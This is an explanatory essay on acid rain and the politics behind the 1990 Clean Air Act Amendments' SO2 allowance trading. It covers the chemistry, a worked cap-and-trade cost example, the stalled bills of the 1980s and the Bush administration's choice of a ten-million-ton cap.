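# Acid rain, the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments and market-based remedies

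## Acid rain, pollution rules and tradable permits

Acid rain is rain, snow, fog or dry dust that carries sulfuric and nitric acid to the ground. The acids form in the air from sulfur dioxide (SO2) and nitrogen oxides, which come mostly from burning fossil fuels. American politicians argued about acid rain through the 1980s without passing a law. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which a Democratic Congress had approved with large majorities from both parties. Title IV, the acid rain part of the law, aimed to cut annual SO2 emissions by ten million tons from their 1980 level, and it held power plants to about half of their 1980 emissions. It was the first large pollution program to set a national limit, divide it into one-ton permits, and let power companies buy, sell or save them.

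Whether the permits brought the two parties together is a political question, but answering it takes some chemistry, to establish who causes the damage and who suffers it, and some economics, to establish how a permit market changes the cost of the cleanup and who pays.

### How the acid forms and travels

Coal contains sulfur, so power plants that burn it emit sulfur dioxide (SO2). In the air, SO2 and nitrogen oxides react with water and oxygen to form acids. These acids come down in two ways, according to *What is Acid Rain?* from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In wet deposition, they fall with rain, snow, fog or hail. In dry deposition, acidic particles and gases settle on leaves, buildings and water, and the next rain washes them off, so the runoff can be more acidic than the rain itself. Normal rain has a pH of about 5.6 (7 is neutral, and lower numbers mean more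 acid) because carbon dioxide from the air dissolves into it. Acid rain usually has a pH between 4.2 and 4.4. Each whole step on the pH scale is a factor of ten, so acid rain is roughly 16 to 25 times as acidic as normal rain.

Electric utilities produced about 70 percent of American SO2 emissions in 1985, and coal-fired units produced 96 percent of the utilities' share, according to Joskow and Schmalensee in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*.

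Earlier regulation is part of the reason acid rain fell so far from the coal plants. From the 1970s, federal law limited the concentration of SO2 in local air, and utilities could meet a local limit by building taller chimneys. They built more than 400 tall stacks, many of them over 500 feet, according to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*. The air near the plants improved, but the gas came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away. Schmalensee and Stavins go so far as to call acid rain largely a consequence of compliance with the local standards. The tall stacks also increased the total amount of acid, because the longer SO2 stays aloft, the more of it turns into sulfates and sulfuric acid. Since the prevailing winds blow from west to east, sulfur from the upper Midwest and the Ohio River Valley ended up in the northeastern states and eastern Canada.

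The best-known of those lakes lie in the Adirondacks, a mountain region in northern New York State. In the 1980s, a company set up by utilities and state officials surveyed 1,469 Adirondack lakes. It found no fish in 346 of them and fewer than ten fish in another 79, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Many Adirondack Lakes Found Too Acidic to Support Fish Life* (1989). In 352 lakes, or 24 percent, the pH was 5 or lower, a level unlikely to support life. Farther south, in the Catskills and the lower Hudson Valley, only 3 percent of 254 lakes were that acidic. Charles Driscoll, an engineer at Syracuse University, traced much of the contamination to SO2 from the Midwest, but he warned that many Adirondack lakes are naturally acidic and that it was too early to blame the Midwest for all of it.

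His caution held up fairly well. Researchers later matched the survey against 50 to 60 years of fish records and concluded in *Fish population losses from Adirondack lakes* that 16 to 19 percent of the lakes with adequate records appeared to have lost at least one fish population to acidification. Brook trout and acid-sensitive minnows suffered most, while bass and brown trout, which live in larger and lower lakes, suffered little or no harm. Acidification was not the dominant influence on the region's fish. New competitors and predators, changes in stocking and the deliberate clearing of lakes had also removed populations, so a raw count of fishless lakes overstates the damage from acidification.

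People also feared damage to New England and southeastern Canada, to trees in sensitive forests, and to buildings. Clean Air Task Force's *Acid Rain Report* (2019) forecasts damage to nearly 100,000 Canadian lakes and a continued decline of Atlantic salmon in Nova Scotia, even after the cuts that the 1990 law required. These forecasts come from a campaign group and postdate the law, so they are more an indication of the scale of damage activists had in mind than a measurement.

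### Rules, taxes and permits

Until 1990 American air pollution law mostly dealt with sources one by one. Regulators either set the same emission limit for every plant in a class or specified the equipment each plant had to install. A standard that took effect in 1971, for instance, limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of SO2 per million British thermal units of heat. Economists came to call this approach "command-and-control", a label that Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*, admit is "somewhat pejorative" and brings Soviet planning to mind.

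The main objection to a uniform limit on emission rates is its cost. Plants differ in age, design and fuel, so the same cut may be cheap at one and very expensive at another, and a uniform rule does not account for this. A plant that already meets its limit also gains nothing by cutting emissions further. Finally, limiting the emission rate does not limit total emissions, because a plant that burns more coal at the same emission rate emits more sulfur.

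Pollution rules have an advantage over tradable permits in that they require every source to do at least a minimum of cleanup, wherever it is. That matters when the harm depends on location, and northeastern states worried that upwind plants would buy permits instead of cutting their emissions.

The alternative is to put a price on emissions and let each firm decide how to respond. A government can tax each ton, or it can fix the total and issue permits for that amount (cap-and-trade). A tax sets the price but leaves the size of the cut uncertain, while a cap sets the total and lets the price vary. Chan and colleagues list further points on each side. A tax avoids disputes over who gets the permits, but legislators tend to fill tax laws with exemptions. Firms then face different prices for the same ton, which undermines the economic logic, whereas giving out free permits keeps the price the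 same for every firm. Taxes are also, "perhaps decisively", very unpopular because their cost is visible.

The idea of tradable permits took about a dozen years to develop. By the late 1950s economists and policymakers held firm views on pollution that Tietenberg, in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*, calls "worlds apart". In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if the law makes clear who holds the right to pollute or to be free of pollution, and bargaining costs little, the parties will strike an efficient deal whoever starts with the right. This works for a factory and its one neighbor but works badly for hundreds of power plants and millions of people downwind, so *Instruments for Environmental Policy* describes Coase's solution as having limited relevance to the major environmental problems.

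Thomas Crocker in 1966 and John Dales in 1968 proposed a market in rights to emit. The government would set the total and polluters would trade among themselves, so victims would not need to bargain with anyone. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved that such a market could control pollution efficiently. He started from Kenneth Arrow's work, which showed that markets could in principle handle pollution if every combination of polluter, victim and type of harm were its own commodity. But each of those markets would have only one buyer and one seller, so there would be no competition to discipline the price. Permits avoid this problem because many firms need them and any of those firms can sell them.

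### A worked example

Two power plants, A and B, each emit 20,000 tons of SO2 a year. The government wants to halve the 40,000-ton total. Plant A can cut emissions for $200 a ton, perhaps because it can easily switch to cleaner coal, while plant B can do so for $600 a ton.

Under a uniform rule each plant cuts 10,000 tons. A spends $2 million and B spends $6 million, so the cleanup costs $8 million.

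If the government instead gives each plant 10,000 permits and lets them trade at $400 each, A eliminates all of its 20,000 tons for $4 million and sells its permits to B for $4 million. A's net cost is zero, against $2 million under the rule. B goes on emitting 20,000 tons and pays $4 million for the permits, against $6 million under the rule. Each plant is $2 million better off, and total emissions are 20,000 tons either way. Any price between $200 and $600 would leave both plants better off, and $400 splits the gain evenly.

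What happens if the government hands out the permits differently? The table keeps the price at $400.

| Who gets the 20,000 permits | A emits | B emits | A's net cost | B's net cost | Cost of the cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0 | 20,000 | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| All to A | 0 | 20,000 | gains $4 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| All to B | 0 | 20,000 | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
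| Neither; the government sells them | 0 | 20,000 | $4 million | $8 million | $4 million |

The emissions columns never change, which illustrates Montgomery's result that the final pattern of emissions, and the cost of achieving it, do not depend on who first receives the permits. A plant that starts with *a* permits, emits *e* tons and faces a permit price *p* pays *c(e)* + *p(e − a)*, where *c(e)* is its cost of holding emissions down to *e*. The initial allocation enters only as the fixed sum *pa*, so it affects the plant's wealth but not which *e* is cheapest. Each plant cuts emissions until cutting another ton would cost more than a permit. All plants therefore end up with the same marginal cost, which is the condition for the lowest total cost.

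Legislators can therefore give permits to whichever companies or districts would otherwise object, without changing total emissions or the cost of the cleanup. Hahn and Stavins, in *Why cap-and-trade should (and does) have appeal to politicians*, call this the "independence property". A government that sells the permits gives up this way of winning support. In the last row of the table, the two plants together pay $12 million, of which $8 million goes to the Treasury.

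The main condition is that trading must itself cost little. In the example each permit that moves from A to B creates $400 of gain for the two to share. If finding a partner, negotiating and satisfying regulators ate up more than $400 a permit, no one would trade, and the plants would be stuck with whatever they first received. Should all the permits have gone to A, B would have to cut its entire 20,000 tons for $12 million, which is worse than the uniform rule. A firm big enough to move the permit price can also break the result, as Hahn and Stavins point out. There is some evidence on how the property fares in practice. In a Southern California permit program called RECLAIM, chance determined which of the program's allocation cycles a facility belonged to, and the researchers behind *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2008) used that to test whether initial permits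 affected emissions. They could not reject the hypothesis of no effect. (That is weaker than showing that there is none.)

The two-plant example leaves out location. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, explain that Montgomery proved the general result for permits that specify where the pollution lands. A plant then needs a separate permit for every place its smoke reaches, in proportion to how much a ton from its stack adds to the pollution there, and Krupnick and colleagues expected the paperwork to be heavy. Montgomery also considered simpler permits to emit, with a ban on any trade that raised pollution anywhere, and found that only some initial allocations of these lead to the cheapest outcome. The SO2 permits of 1990 were simpler still, since a ton counted the same whether it was emitted in Ohio or Florida. Such a market can reach a national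 total cheaply, but the theory does not guarantee that any particular lake will be protected. Location doesn't matter for carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but Chan and colleagues place SO2 somewhere between a local pollutant and a global one.

### Cheaper, deeper, or easier to support

Advocates of permit markets tend to make several claims at once, and the acid rain case tests them differently.

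The claim that tradable permits are cheaper is an economic one. The two plants illustrate the reasoning, since with permits they make the same cut for $4 million instead of $8 million. Researchers can check the claim against what power companies spent, and most estimates for the SO2 program show savings, though the amounts vary widely.

Trading allows a *deeper cut* if the government has a budget in mind, explicit or not. If the two plants spend the $8 million that the uniform rule would have cost, $4 million covers A's 20,000 tons and the other $4 million covers nearly 6,700 tons at B, so the same money removes a third more sulfur. Chan and colleagues believe that something like this happened in 1990. They judge that without cap-and-trade, the Bush administration would probably not have endorsed a cut of ten million tons and Congress would probably not have passed it. Stavins, one of them,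 had promoted the idea in Washington before the law existed, so this is partly a participant's view. Their claim is about the size of the cut, so it could be true even if every vote for the law came from people who had wanted action on acid rain all along.

The *political* claim is that a market remedy lets people who dislike regulation support action they would otherwise oppose. The market is supposed to remove their objection to government telling companies what to do, not an objection to cost. A legislator who minded only the cost would have accepted a cheap rule as readily as a cheap market, and one whose district received free permits might have accepted a subsidy instead. Both would be recorded as voting for a bill with permits in it, but neither vote would be evidence for the political claim. Evidence would be a legislator or interest group that rejected a rule, then accepted a market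 at about the same cost because it objected to government telling companies what to do.

A market can also drive away supporters of regulation. In the late 1980s the main opponents of the approach were environmental groups and Democrats, some of whom thought it immoral to let a company "pay to pollute" and feared that a tradable permit would amount to a right to emit. They preferred minimum standards for every source. The political claim holds only if the market won over more opponents of regulation than the number of supporters it drove away.

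## Why acid rain bills failed from 1977 to 1988

In 1990, supporters of a permit market would have had to win over opponents who had taken their positions years before Congress considered one. Their dispute dates to the 1970s, when Congress and EPA decided which power plants had to clean up and how.

### The rule for new plants

The 1970 Clean Air Act Amendments left the regulation of existing plants largely to the states. Each state decided how to meet the federal limit on SO2 in local air, and some regulated their old plants much more strictly than others. Only new plants had to meet the 1971 standard of 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu). Congress believed that adding controls was most economical when a company was expanding or changing its plant, according to *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* in Issues in Science and Technology. That approach makes sense for cars, which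 owners replace every few years, but a coal plant can run for decades.

Utilities much preferred tall chimneys to scrubbers, which remove SO2 from exhaust gas. In the mid-1970s Donald Cook, the head of American Electric Power, then the country's largest privately owned utility, ran a $3.5 million campaign of full-page advertisements against scrubbers. The advertisements were so strident that two senior federal officials protested publicly, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*.

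Congress amended the Act again in 1977, still to address local air quality rather than acid rain. It sharply limited the use of tall stacks and called for a stricter standard for new plants, which EPA issued in 1979. A new coal plant still had to emit less than 1.2 pounds of SO2 per million Btu, but it now also had to remove 90 percent of the SO2 its coal would otherwise have released, or 70 percent if that brought emissions below 0.6 pounds. Because this "percent reduction" standard measured the cut against the plant's own coal, a utility got no credit for buying cleaner coal and in effect had to install a scrubber.

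Suppose a new plant in Wyoming burns coal that would release 0.8 pounds of SO2 per million Btu, and a new plant in Ohio burns coal that would release 6 pounds. The Wyoming plant meets the 1971 limit without control equipment. Under the 1979 standard, it must remove 70 percent of the SO2 and emit 0.24 pounds, while the Ohio plant must remove 90 percent and emit 0.6. Both companies pay for scrubbers, but the Wyoming plant's removes about a tenth as much sulfur for the same amount of heat.

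### Who wanted scrubbers

The best-known explanation of this rule, which required a scrubber at every new plant, is in Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). The subtitle calls the result a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". Most high-sulfur coal lies in the East and most low-sulfur coal west of the Mississippi. A utility free to choose would often have bought western coal, or washed its coal before burning it, which removes up to 40 percent of the SO2. A scrubber cost $56 million on average and added 15 percent to the cost of building a plant, according to *Political Pollution*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine Reason. The rule removed much of low-sulfur coal's advantage.

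According to the review, the rule's supporters included the Senate's Democratic leader and the chairmen of the House and Senate committees that authorized EPA's funding, all from West Virginia, a leading producer of high-sulfur coal. The United Mine Workers, which organized almost entirely in the East, also supported it. Environmental groups backed it because it made western plants, which already burned low-sulfur coal, cut their emissions further.

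In Ohio, the union asked EPA to use another section of the Act, meant to prevent local job losses, against utilities that wanted to burn low-sulfur coal. It acted for some 16,000 miners in Ohio and northern West Virginia, according to a court ruling that the Environmental Law Reporter published in 1979.

In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, Ackerman and Hassler argued that the standard would cost the public "tens of billions of dollars" (quoted in Brady's 1982 review) for results that EPA could have achieved more cheaply. They also argued that it would make the air dirtier in parts of the East and Midwest, because utilities would keep old plants running rather than build expensive new ones.

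The second charge is the weaker of the two. Smith and Randle (1981), in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, replied that the book's numbers came from EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required 90 percent removal everywhere, and that the book hardly examined the more flexible standard EPA adopted. Compared with the 1971 rule, Midwest emissions in 1995 were projected to be 171,000 tons higher under the proposal but 186,000 tons lower under the final standard. Nationally, the final standard would remove about 3.4 million tons, or 14 percent.

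Lowell Smith was an EPA official who had managed one of the agency's studies of the standard, so he was defending his own agency's work. His forecast for the Midwest also depends on dry scrubbing, then a new technique, being cheaper than the older wet method. If the two cost the same, the model projected a slight rise in Midwestern emissions. A federal appeals court upheld the standard in April 1981, but it ruled on whether EPA had acted reasonably, not whether the rule was the best available.

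According to Joskow and Schmalensee, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83 percent of power-plant SO2 by 1985. Units that emitted at least 2.5 pounds per million Btu, more than twice that limit, produced 63 percent. They blame what they call "new-source bias". A company that must buy a scrubber for a new plant but not for an old one has a good reason to repair the old one and keep running it. They think the percent reduction rule may well have made the air dirtier on balance.

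The 83 percent figure shows that most of the sulfur came from plants that the national standard did not cover. It does not by itself establish that the standard kept those plants running. A plant built in 1965 was only twenty years old in 1985 and would probably have been running under any rule, and the Midwest was growing slowly and needed few new plants. Smith and Randle point out that EPA could not regulate the older plants under the section of the Act that governed new ones. A large national cut therefore needed a new law, which would have to impose costs on the places that the earlier laws had spared.

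### Where the sulfur came from

Joskow and Schmalensee calculated each state's power-plant emissions in the mid-1980s and divided them by its population. Some of their figures are below.

| State | Pounds of SO2 per person | Total, thousands of tons |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 1,030 | 963 |
| Indiana | 551 | 1,520 |
| Wyoming | 548 | 127 |
| Ohio | 426 | 2,303 |
| Illinois | 177 | 1,013 |
| New York | 45 | 397 |
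| Maine | 21 | 12 |
| Vermont | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| California | 0.5 | 7 |

Most of the states with the highest figures were near high-sulfur coal and had old plants because they had grown little since 1970. Wyoming is an exception. It generated a lot of electricity for its few residents, but its plants burned low-sulfur coal and emitted little SO2 per unit of heat.

Ohio and Indiana would have borne much of the cost of a national cleanup, while much of the benefit would have gone downwind to New York, New England and Canada. That alone would have made a bill hard to pass, but the West also objected. Since the 1979 standard, its fast-growing states had paid for scrubbers even on plants that burned low-sulfur coal, and they did not want to pay for Ohio's scrubbers too.

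Congress could reduce the cost to the Midwest in two ways, but each lost votes elsewhere. It could fund the cleanup with a small nationwide tax on electricity, so that Midwestern customers would not face the whole increase in their bills. Philip Sharp, an Indiana Democrat who chaired the House energy subcommittee, favored this. But Californians would be paying to clean up plants in Ohio, although California's own plants emitted half a pound per person. Alternatively, Congress could require scrubbers on old plants, which would save the miners' jobs but raise the total cost. Western and northeastern states opposed both the tax and any further scrubbing requirement, while the high-sulfur coal states of the Midwest and Appalachia generally opposed any new controls.

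### More than seventy proposals

Chan and colleagues count more than 70 legislative proposals in the ten years before the Bush plan. Most called for cuts of between 6 and 12 million tons a year and targeted the dirtiest plants, often with some version of the 1.2-pound limit. Several set a statewide limit and let the state decide which plants should cut emissions, because lawmakers already knew that the cost of doing so varied greatly from plant to plant.

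The most promising House bill came in April 1986, led by Democrats Gerry Sikorski of Minnesota and Bill Richardson of New Mexico and Republicans Silvio Conte of Massachusetts and Sherwood Boehlert of New York. It would have cut SO2 by 10 million tons a year, let each state choose how, and protected customers from steep electric bills, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1986 Scorecard Vote*. The Los Angeles Times's *Bipartisan Acid Rain Control Bill Introduced in House* reported 150 co-sponsors. The bill had 162 by the time the health and environment subcommittee approved it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Passing the acid test*. It still needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee, and it never reached the House floor.

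The bill had Republican sponsors and left the method of cutting emissions open, which is much of what advocates later praised in cap-and-trade. Its failure shows that flexibility and bipartisan support were not enough to get a bill past the people who controlled the legislative calendar. The bill had no tradable permits, so its failure doesn't show whether they would have helped.

### Dingell, Byrd and Reagan

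John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who became chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981, was more concerned with protecting Detroit's car makers than with power plants. Any bill that reopened the Clean Air Act was likely to tighten the limits on car exhaust too, so he blocked them all. His chief opponent was Henry Waxman, a Los Angeles Democrat who chaired the committee's health and environment subcommittee. In late 1983, a Senate committee held hearings on revising the Act but the House held none, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1984) noted Waxman's frustration. By September 15, 1988, 230 members, a majority of the House, had signed a letter urging Dingell's committee to move clean air and acid rain legislation toward a floor vote, according to the League of Conservation Voters (1988). A Democrat and a Republican led the effort. The letter did not settle who would pay, so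 signing it was easier than voting for a particular bill, but most members plainly did not oppose clean air legislation.

Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader, was the obstacle in the Senate in 1987 and 1988. His state had the highest emissions per person in the country and mined high-sulfur coal that other states burned. In late 1987 the Senate environment committee approved a bill from George Mitchell, a Maine Democrat, to cut SO2 by 12 million tons. Byrd refused to bring it to the floor, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Acid Rain*. But he did not control the floor from 1981 through 1986, when Republicans held the majority, and no acid rain bill became law in those years either.

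The 1988 attempt got furthest. Congress had set a deadline of December 1987 for cities to meet the standards for smog and carbon monoxide. When many were about to miss it, Congress postponed the penalties by only eight months, to keep pressure on itself to pass a broad clean air bill. The new deadline passed in August 1988 while members were away, and by October the effort had collapsed, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1989) recounts. Mitchell and Byrd had by then reached a compromise, but it did not save the bill. Mitchell blamed the electric utilities, the car industry and the environmental lobby for refusing to give ground, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Acid rain bill washes down the Senate drain* (1988).

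President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, generally opposed environmental regulation. Waxman complained in an article that David Stockman, the budget director, and his accountants were setting environmental policy. They had concluded that acid rain controls were not worth the cost, and Waxman objected that healthy lakes and fewer cases of asthma are hard to price. Waxman was a partisan in the fight, but the White House does seem to have objected on grounds of cost and principle rather than on behalf of one region.

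Canada pressed Reagan throughout his presidency to act on acid rain. In March 1986 he endorsed a joint American and Canadian study and acknowledged that the problem was serious, but he proposed no limits on emissions. Instead, he offered a $5 billion program to bring cleaner coal technologies to market, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Welcome action on acid rain*.

Opponents of controls often said the science was too uncertain to act on. Congress had created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to resolve such disputes, and the program spent about $600 million through the end of 1990. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, its work had no visible effect on the 1990 debates in Congress. The reasons people gave included NAPAP's focus on good science rather than on questions that would help legislators choose a policy, and its lack of support from environmental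 groups. A simpler reason is that better measurements of lakes could not settle whether Ohio's electricity customers or California's should pay for Ohio's scrubbers, which was much of what Congress was arguing about by the late 1980s.

The conflict ran mainly between regions and between kinds of coal. Two of the three men blocking the bills, Dingell and Byrd, were Democrats, and Republicans from New York, Massachusetts and Vermont were among those pushing for controls. Of the three, only Reagan objected to regulation as such, the objection that a market remedy is supposed to remove. Dingell was protecting the car industry, and permits for power plants would not have addressed that concern. Byrd had reason to dislike a permit market because it would leave utilities free to stop buying West Virginia's coal, whereas a scrubber requirement would keep them burning it.

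Opponents of the bills were nonetheless losing strength. Average daily employment in eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. The share of Americans who agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvements must continue regardless of cost rose from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent in 1989. In January 1989 Reagan left office and Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader, but Dingell remained chairman of his committee.

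## How the Bush administration came to propose emissions trading, 1988–1989

The permit market that George H. W. Bush proposed in 1989 had small precedents at EPA, which had let some polluters trade since the 1970s. Under a "bubble", a power plant could exceed its target at one smokestack as long as its total emissions fell. Brian McLean, a career EPA official, later wrote that these programs only added flexibility to the existing rules (McCauley, Barron and Coleman 2008, *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*). Companies also needed government approval for each trade, which hampered the program, according to Stavins (2005), *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*.

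Trading worked better for lead. When EPA made refiners phase lead out of gasoline in the 1980s, it let them trade or save rights to the lead they could still add, without requiring approval for each trade. Stavins, writing in the environmental magazine Grist, puts the savings at about $250 million a year. The market was temporary because lead was being phased out. C. Boyden Gray, a conservative lawyer who advised Bush while Bush was Reagan's vice president, had worked on the lead program, so he had experience with a permit market before he took up acid rain.

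In 1981 the Harvard political scientist Steven Kelman surveyed congressional staff and found that Republicans tended to support market remedies because "the free market works", while Democrats tended to oppose them. According to Stavins, neither group showed much grasp of the economic argument. He thinks the cost of pollution control had begun to change some minds by the late 1980s. The country was spending $125 billion a year on it by 1990, nearly four times as much as in 1972 after inflation, and even some liberals and environmentalists doubted that further conventional regulation would achieve much.

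### Project 88 and the EDF plan

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) is an advocacy group founded in 1967 by scientists who had sued to stop use of the pesticide DDT. Its unofficial motto was "Sue the bastards", but it also hired economists, which was unusual for an environmental group. Fred Krupp, who became its president in 1984, remembers the leader of another group calling economics "an advanced form of brain disease". In 1986 Krupp wrote an essay in The Wall Street Journal urging environmentalists to work more with business. Gray called him the day it appeared and invited him to lunch at the White House.

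During 1988 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) circulated a plan to use emissions trading to control acid rain and cut emissions by 12 million tons from 1980 levels. Joskow and Schmalensee write that the plan heavily influenced the administration's work, although officials worried about the size of the cut and whether the plan was workable. Their account is partly first-hand, because Richard Schmalensee helped prepare the administration's proposal. Crocker and Dales had proposed a fixed total with tradable rights twenty years earlier, so EDF's *How economics solved acid rain* is too generous in claiming that EDF devised the cap-and-trade approach. EDF's contribution was to turn the idea into a plan for a particular pollutant and then win support for it in a Republican White House.

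Project 88 began with a conversation among friends in New York in May 1988. Senators Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, had been at school together, and their wives both sat on EDF's board. They wanted the presidential candidates to debate the environment, so the senators raised $100,000 from foundations and hired Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had worked for EDF. He had a draft ready for reviewers by August 10, less than two months after he started. *Project 88: Harnessing Market Forces to Protect Our Environment* (Stavins 1988) covered problems from global warming to hazardous waste and recommended tradable permits for acid rain.

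The senators' aides spent much of August revising the draft. Russ Shay, who worked for Wirth, explained that politicians look at who wins and who loses, rather than at net gains and losses as economists do. Heinz had more to lose than Wirth because Pennsylvania mined high-sulfur coal, the United Mine Workers had just endorsed him for reelection, and the draft encouraged utilities to switch to low-sulfur coal from the West. That encouragement ran against his Senate record, but he let the passage stand.

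The two senators released the draft on October 5. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that it failed to shape the campaign, and its influence came after the election. Their history relies on interviews with the participants, and they produced it in partnership with two Heinz family charities, so it probably gives Heinz at least his full share of the credit. It also shows that Project 88 and the EDF plan came from overlapping groups of people, so they are weaker evidence of a broad movement toward markets than two independent proposals would have been.

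### Bush's campaign promise

Reagan's dislike of regulation had mostly served him well with the public, but by 1988 it was a problem for his vice president, George H. W. Bush. Chan and colleagues write that voters in swing states with large suburban populations cared more about the environment than they had in 1980. That summer Bush trailed Michael Dukakis, the Democratic governor of Massachusetts, in the polls. Robert Grady, Bush's chief speechwriter, recalled that the campaign thought the election would come down to six heavily suburban states. One was New Jersey, where Grady saw a chance "to get to the left on the environment". Dukakis had applied for a permit to dump Massachusetts garbage off the New Jersey coast, and Bush went to a beachfront town in the state to remind voters of this.

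On August 31, 1988, Bush said on the shore of Lake Erie that the time for studying acid rain had ended. He promised to cut SO2 emissions by "millions of tons" on a clear timetable, which was much more than environmentalists expected from a Republican. Chan and colleagues write that the campaign promised to cut acid rain by half.

The promise surprised people because Bush had led Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, which recommended relaxing many environmental rules. The League of Conservation Voters gave him a D. Gray told The New York Times that Bush had opposed Reagan over acid rain inside the administration, but Gray was Bush's counselor and had an interest in saying so.

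Bush also spoke of looking "to the marketplace for innovative solutions" to environmental problems. The promise of a large cut appealed to Grady's suburban voters, who wanted a cleaner environment, and nothing in his account suggests that they cared how utilities provided it. A market-based approach suited Bush's own views and appealed to business and to Republicans who disliked regulation. Chan and colleagues add that economic growth was beginning to slow and that Bush wanted to clean the air at the lowest possible cost. Bush made the Lake Erie promise five weeks before Heinz and Wirth released their draft, so Project 88 is unlikely to be the reason he promised to act, though it may well have affected how he kept the promise.

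### Inside the administration

Between the election and the inauguration, Gray brought Stavins, Krupp and EDF staff to the White House and had EDF's people start drafting legislation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*. Bush then assigned a small group under Roger Porter, his domestic policy adviser, to prepare a clean air bill. The group included Gray, Grady (by then at the White House budget office) and William Reilly, the new head of EPA, whom environmentalists trusted. Porter recalled that Bush wanted market incentives in the bill from the start. Two economists at the president's Council of Economic Advisers, Schmalensee and Robert Hahn, also supported market incentives.

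The main evidence on cost came from ICF, a consulting firm working for EPA. In March 1989 it estimated that cutting 9 million tons through conventional rules would cost utilities $6 billion to $7 billion a year, or roughly $670 to $780 a ton. With even a "very limited" amount of trading, it put the cost at $3.3 billion a year, or about $370 a ton. The estimated savings depended on how rigid ICF assumed the conventional rules would be.

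Some EPA officials preferred those rules anyway. John Schmitz, Gray's deputy, remembers that they had a map of the big Midwestern plants and already knew which technology they wanted on each one. They judged trading by whether it would put the "right technology" on those plants, while the White House lawyers wanted utilities to choose. Krupp thinks power was also a motive, because officials who choose technologies matter to industry and lobbyists. EPA also had a practical reason for caution, since its earlier trading programs had achieved little. Some staff suspected that supporters of trading cared more about saving money than about cleaning the air.

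Accounts differ on how serious the resistance was. Schmitz describes "fights with EPA", whereas Joskow and Schmalensee say that strong support for trading developed within the agency and that the administration adopted it "without much internal warfare". Porter's group finished in about four months, which fits the milder account better.

One of the main simplifications came from within EPA, whose earlier programs relied on permits and credits that regulators had to keep checking. In the spring of 1989 McLean proposed that the government instead measure each plant's emissions with a device and check at the end of the year that the plant held enough allowances to cover them. Joe Goffman, then an EDF lawyer, called this heroic because McLean was proposing to take power away from his own colleagues.

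The White House did not fully understand the plan at first. Its initial wording for the bill had no cap and limited only the rate of emissions at the dirtiest plants, which would have let total emissions grow with electricity production. Nancy Kete, who managed the acid rain program at EPA, realized that the two sides "had been talking past each other for months". EDF argued that allowances would be worth something only if the total was fixed, and it would not support a bill without a cap. Bush accepted the cap, although according to Gray, John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, was furious and said it would "shut the economy down".

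Trading also changed which coal producers would gain. If utilities could choose how to comply, many would buy low-sulfur coal instead of installing scrubbers. Grady described the result as a new coalition of western states, low-sulfur coal producers, northeastern states and people who wanted less intrusive government. Goffman suspects that the White House had worked out that the low-sulfur states had more votes in Congress and used tradable permits as the "flagship idea" for a policy that favored them. Grady's recollection supports his suspicion. However, utilities could have had this choice without a permit market. The 1986 House bill, which let each state decide how to cut emissions, could have allowed the same switch.

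### Why ten million tons

Project 88 did not recommend how much SO2 to cut. Before Heinz met Gray in January 1989 to discuss strategy, his staff warned him that choosing the amount was "the really hard part" and wondered whether it should be 4 million tons or 10 million. Stavins thinks economists did better in this debate than in earlier ones because they left the goal to politicians and argued only about how to reach it.

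The Domestic Policy Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, gave Bush the options of cutting SO2 emissions by 6, 8 or 10 million tons. The only formal economic analysis that White House officials seem to have considered was the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point at which the cost of removing each further ton starts to rise sharply. The first tons are cheap to remove, for example by burning slightly cleaner coal, but plants run out of cheap methods as the cut gets deeper. Officials put the elbow at around 7 or 8 million tons, and an analyst looking only at the curve would have recommended stopping there.

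Under trading, companies make the cheapest cuts first, wherever they are, so the country can remove more sulfur before reaching the elbow, where costs jump. The officials who took part agreed that nobody knew how much more. They could therefore use the elbow to justify a cut of 8 million tons or, with some optimism about trading, 10 million, but not to choose between them.

By June two options were left, cutting 8 million tons by 1995 or 10 million by 2000. Heinz's staff noted that the United Mine Workers expected utilities to break about a dozen coal contracts under the smaller cut and 50 under the larger one. Bush's advisers recommended 8 million, but he chose 10 million.

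Accounts of why Bush chose that number differ but are compatible. Reilly said Bush wanted to soothe Canada, which had pressed Washington about acid rain throughout the 1980s. Others told Smithsonian magazine that the White House was full of sports fans, and that in basketball a player has to score in double digits to count. Chan and colleagues say the number had marketing value because it had two digits and officials could describe it as a 50 percent cut. It was also what many environmentalists had long demanded.

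"Half" was approximate. Ten million tons was about 57 percent of the SO2 that power plants emitted in 1980, and about 39 percent of all American SO2 emissions. George Mitchell's Senate bill called for about the same reduction as Bush's proposal, but its figure was 12 million tons because he measured the cut from the emissions projected for 2000 instead of 1980 levels.

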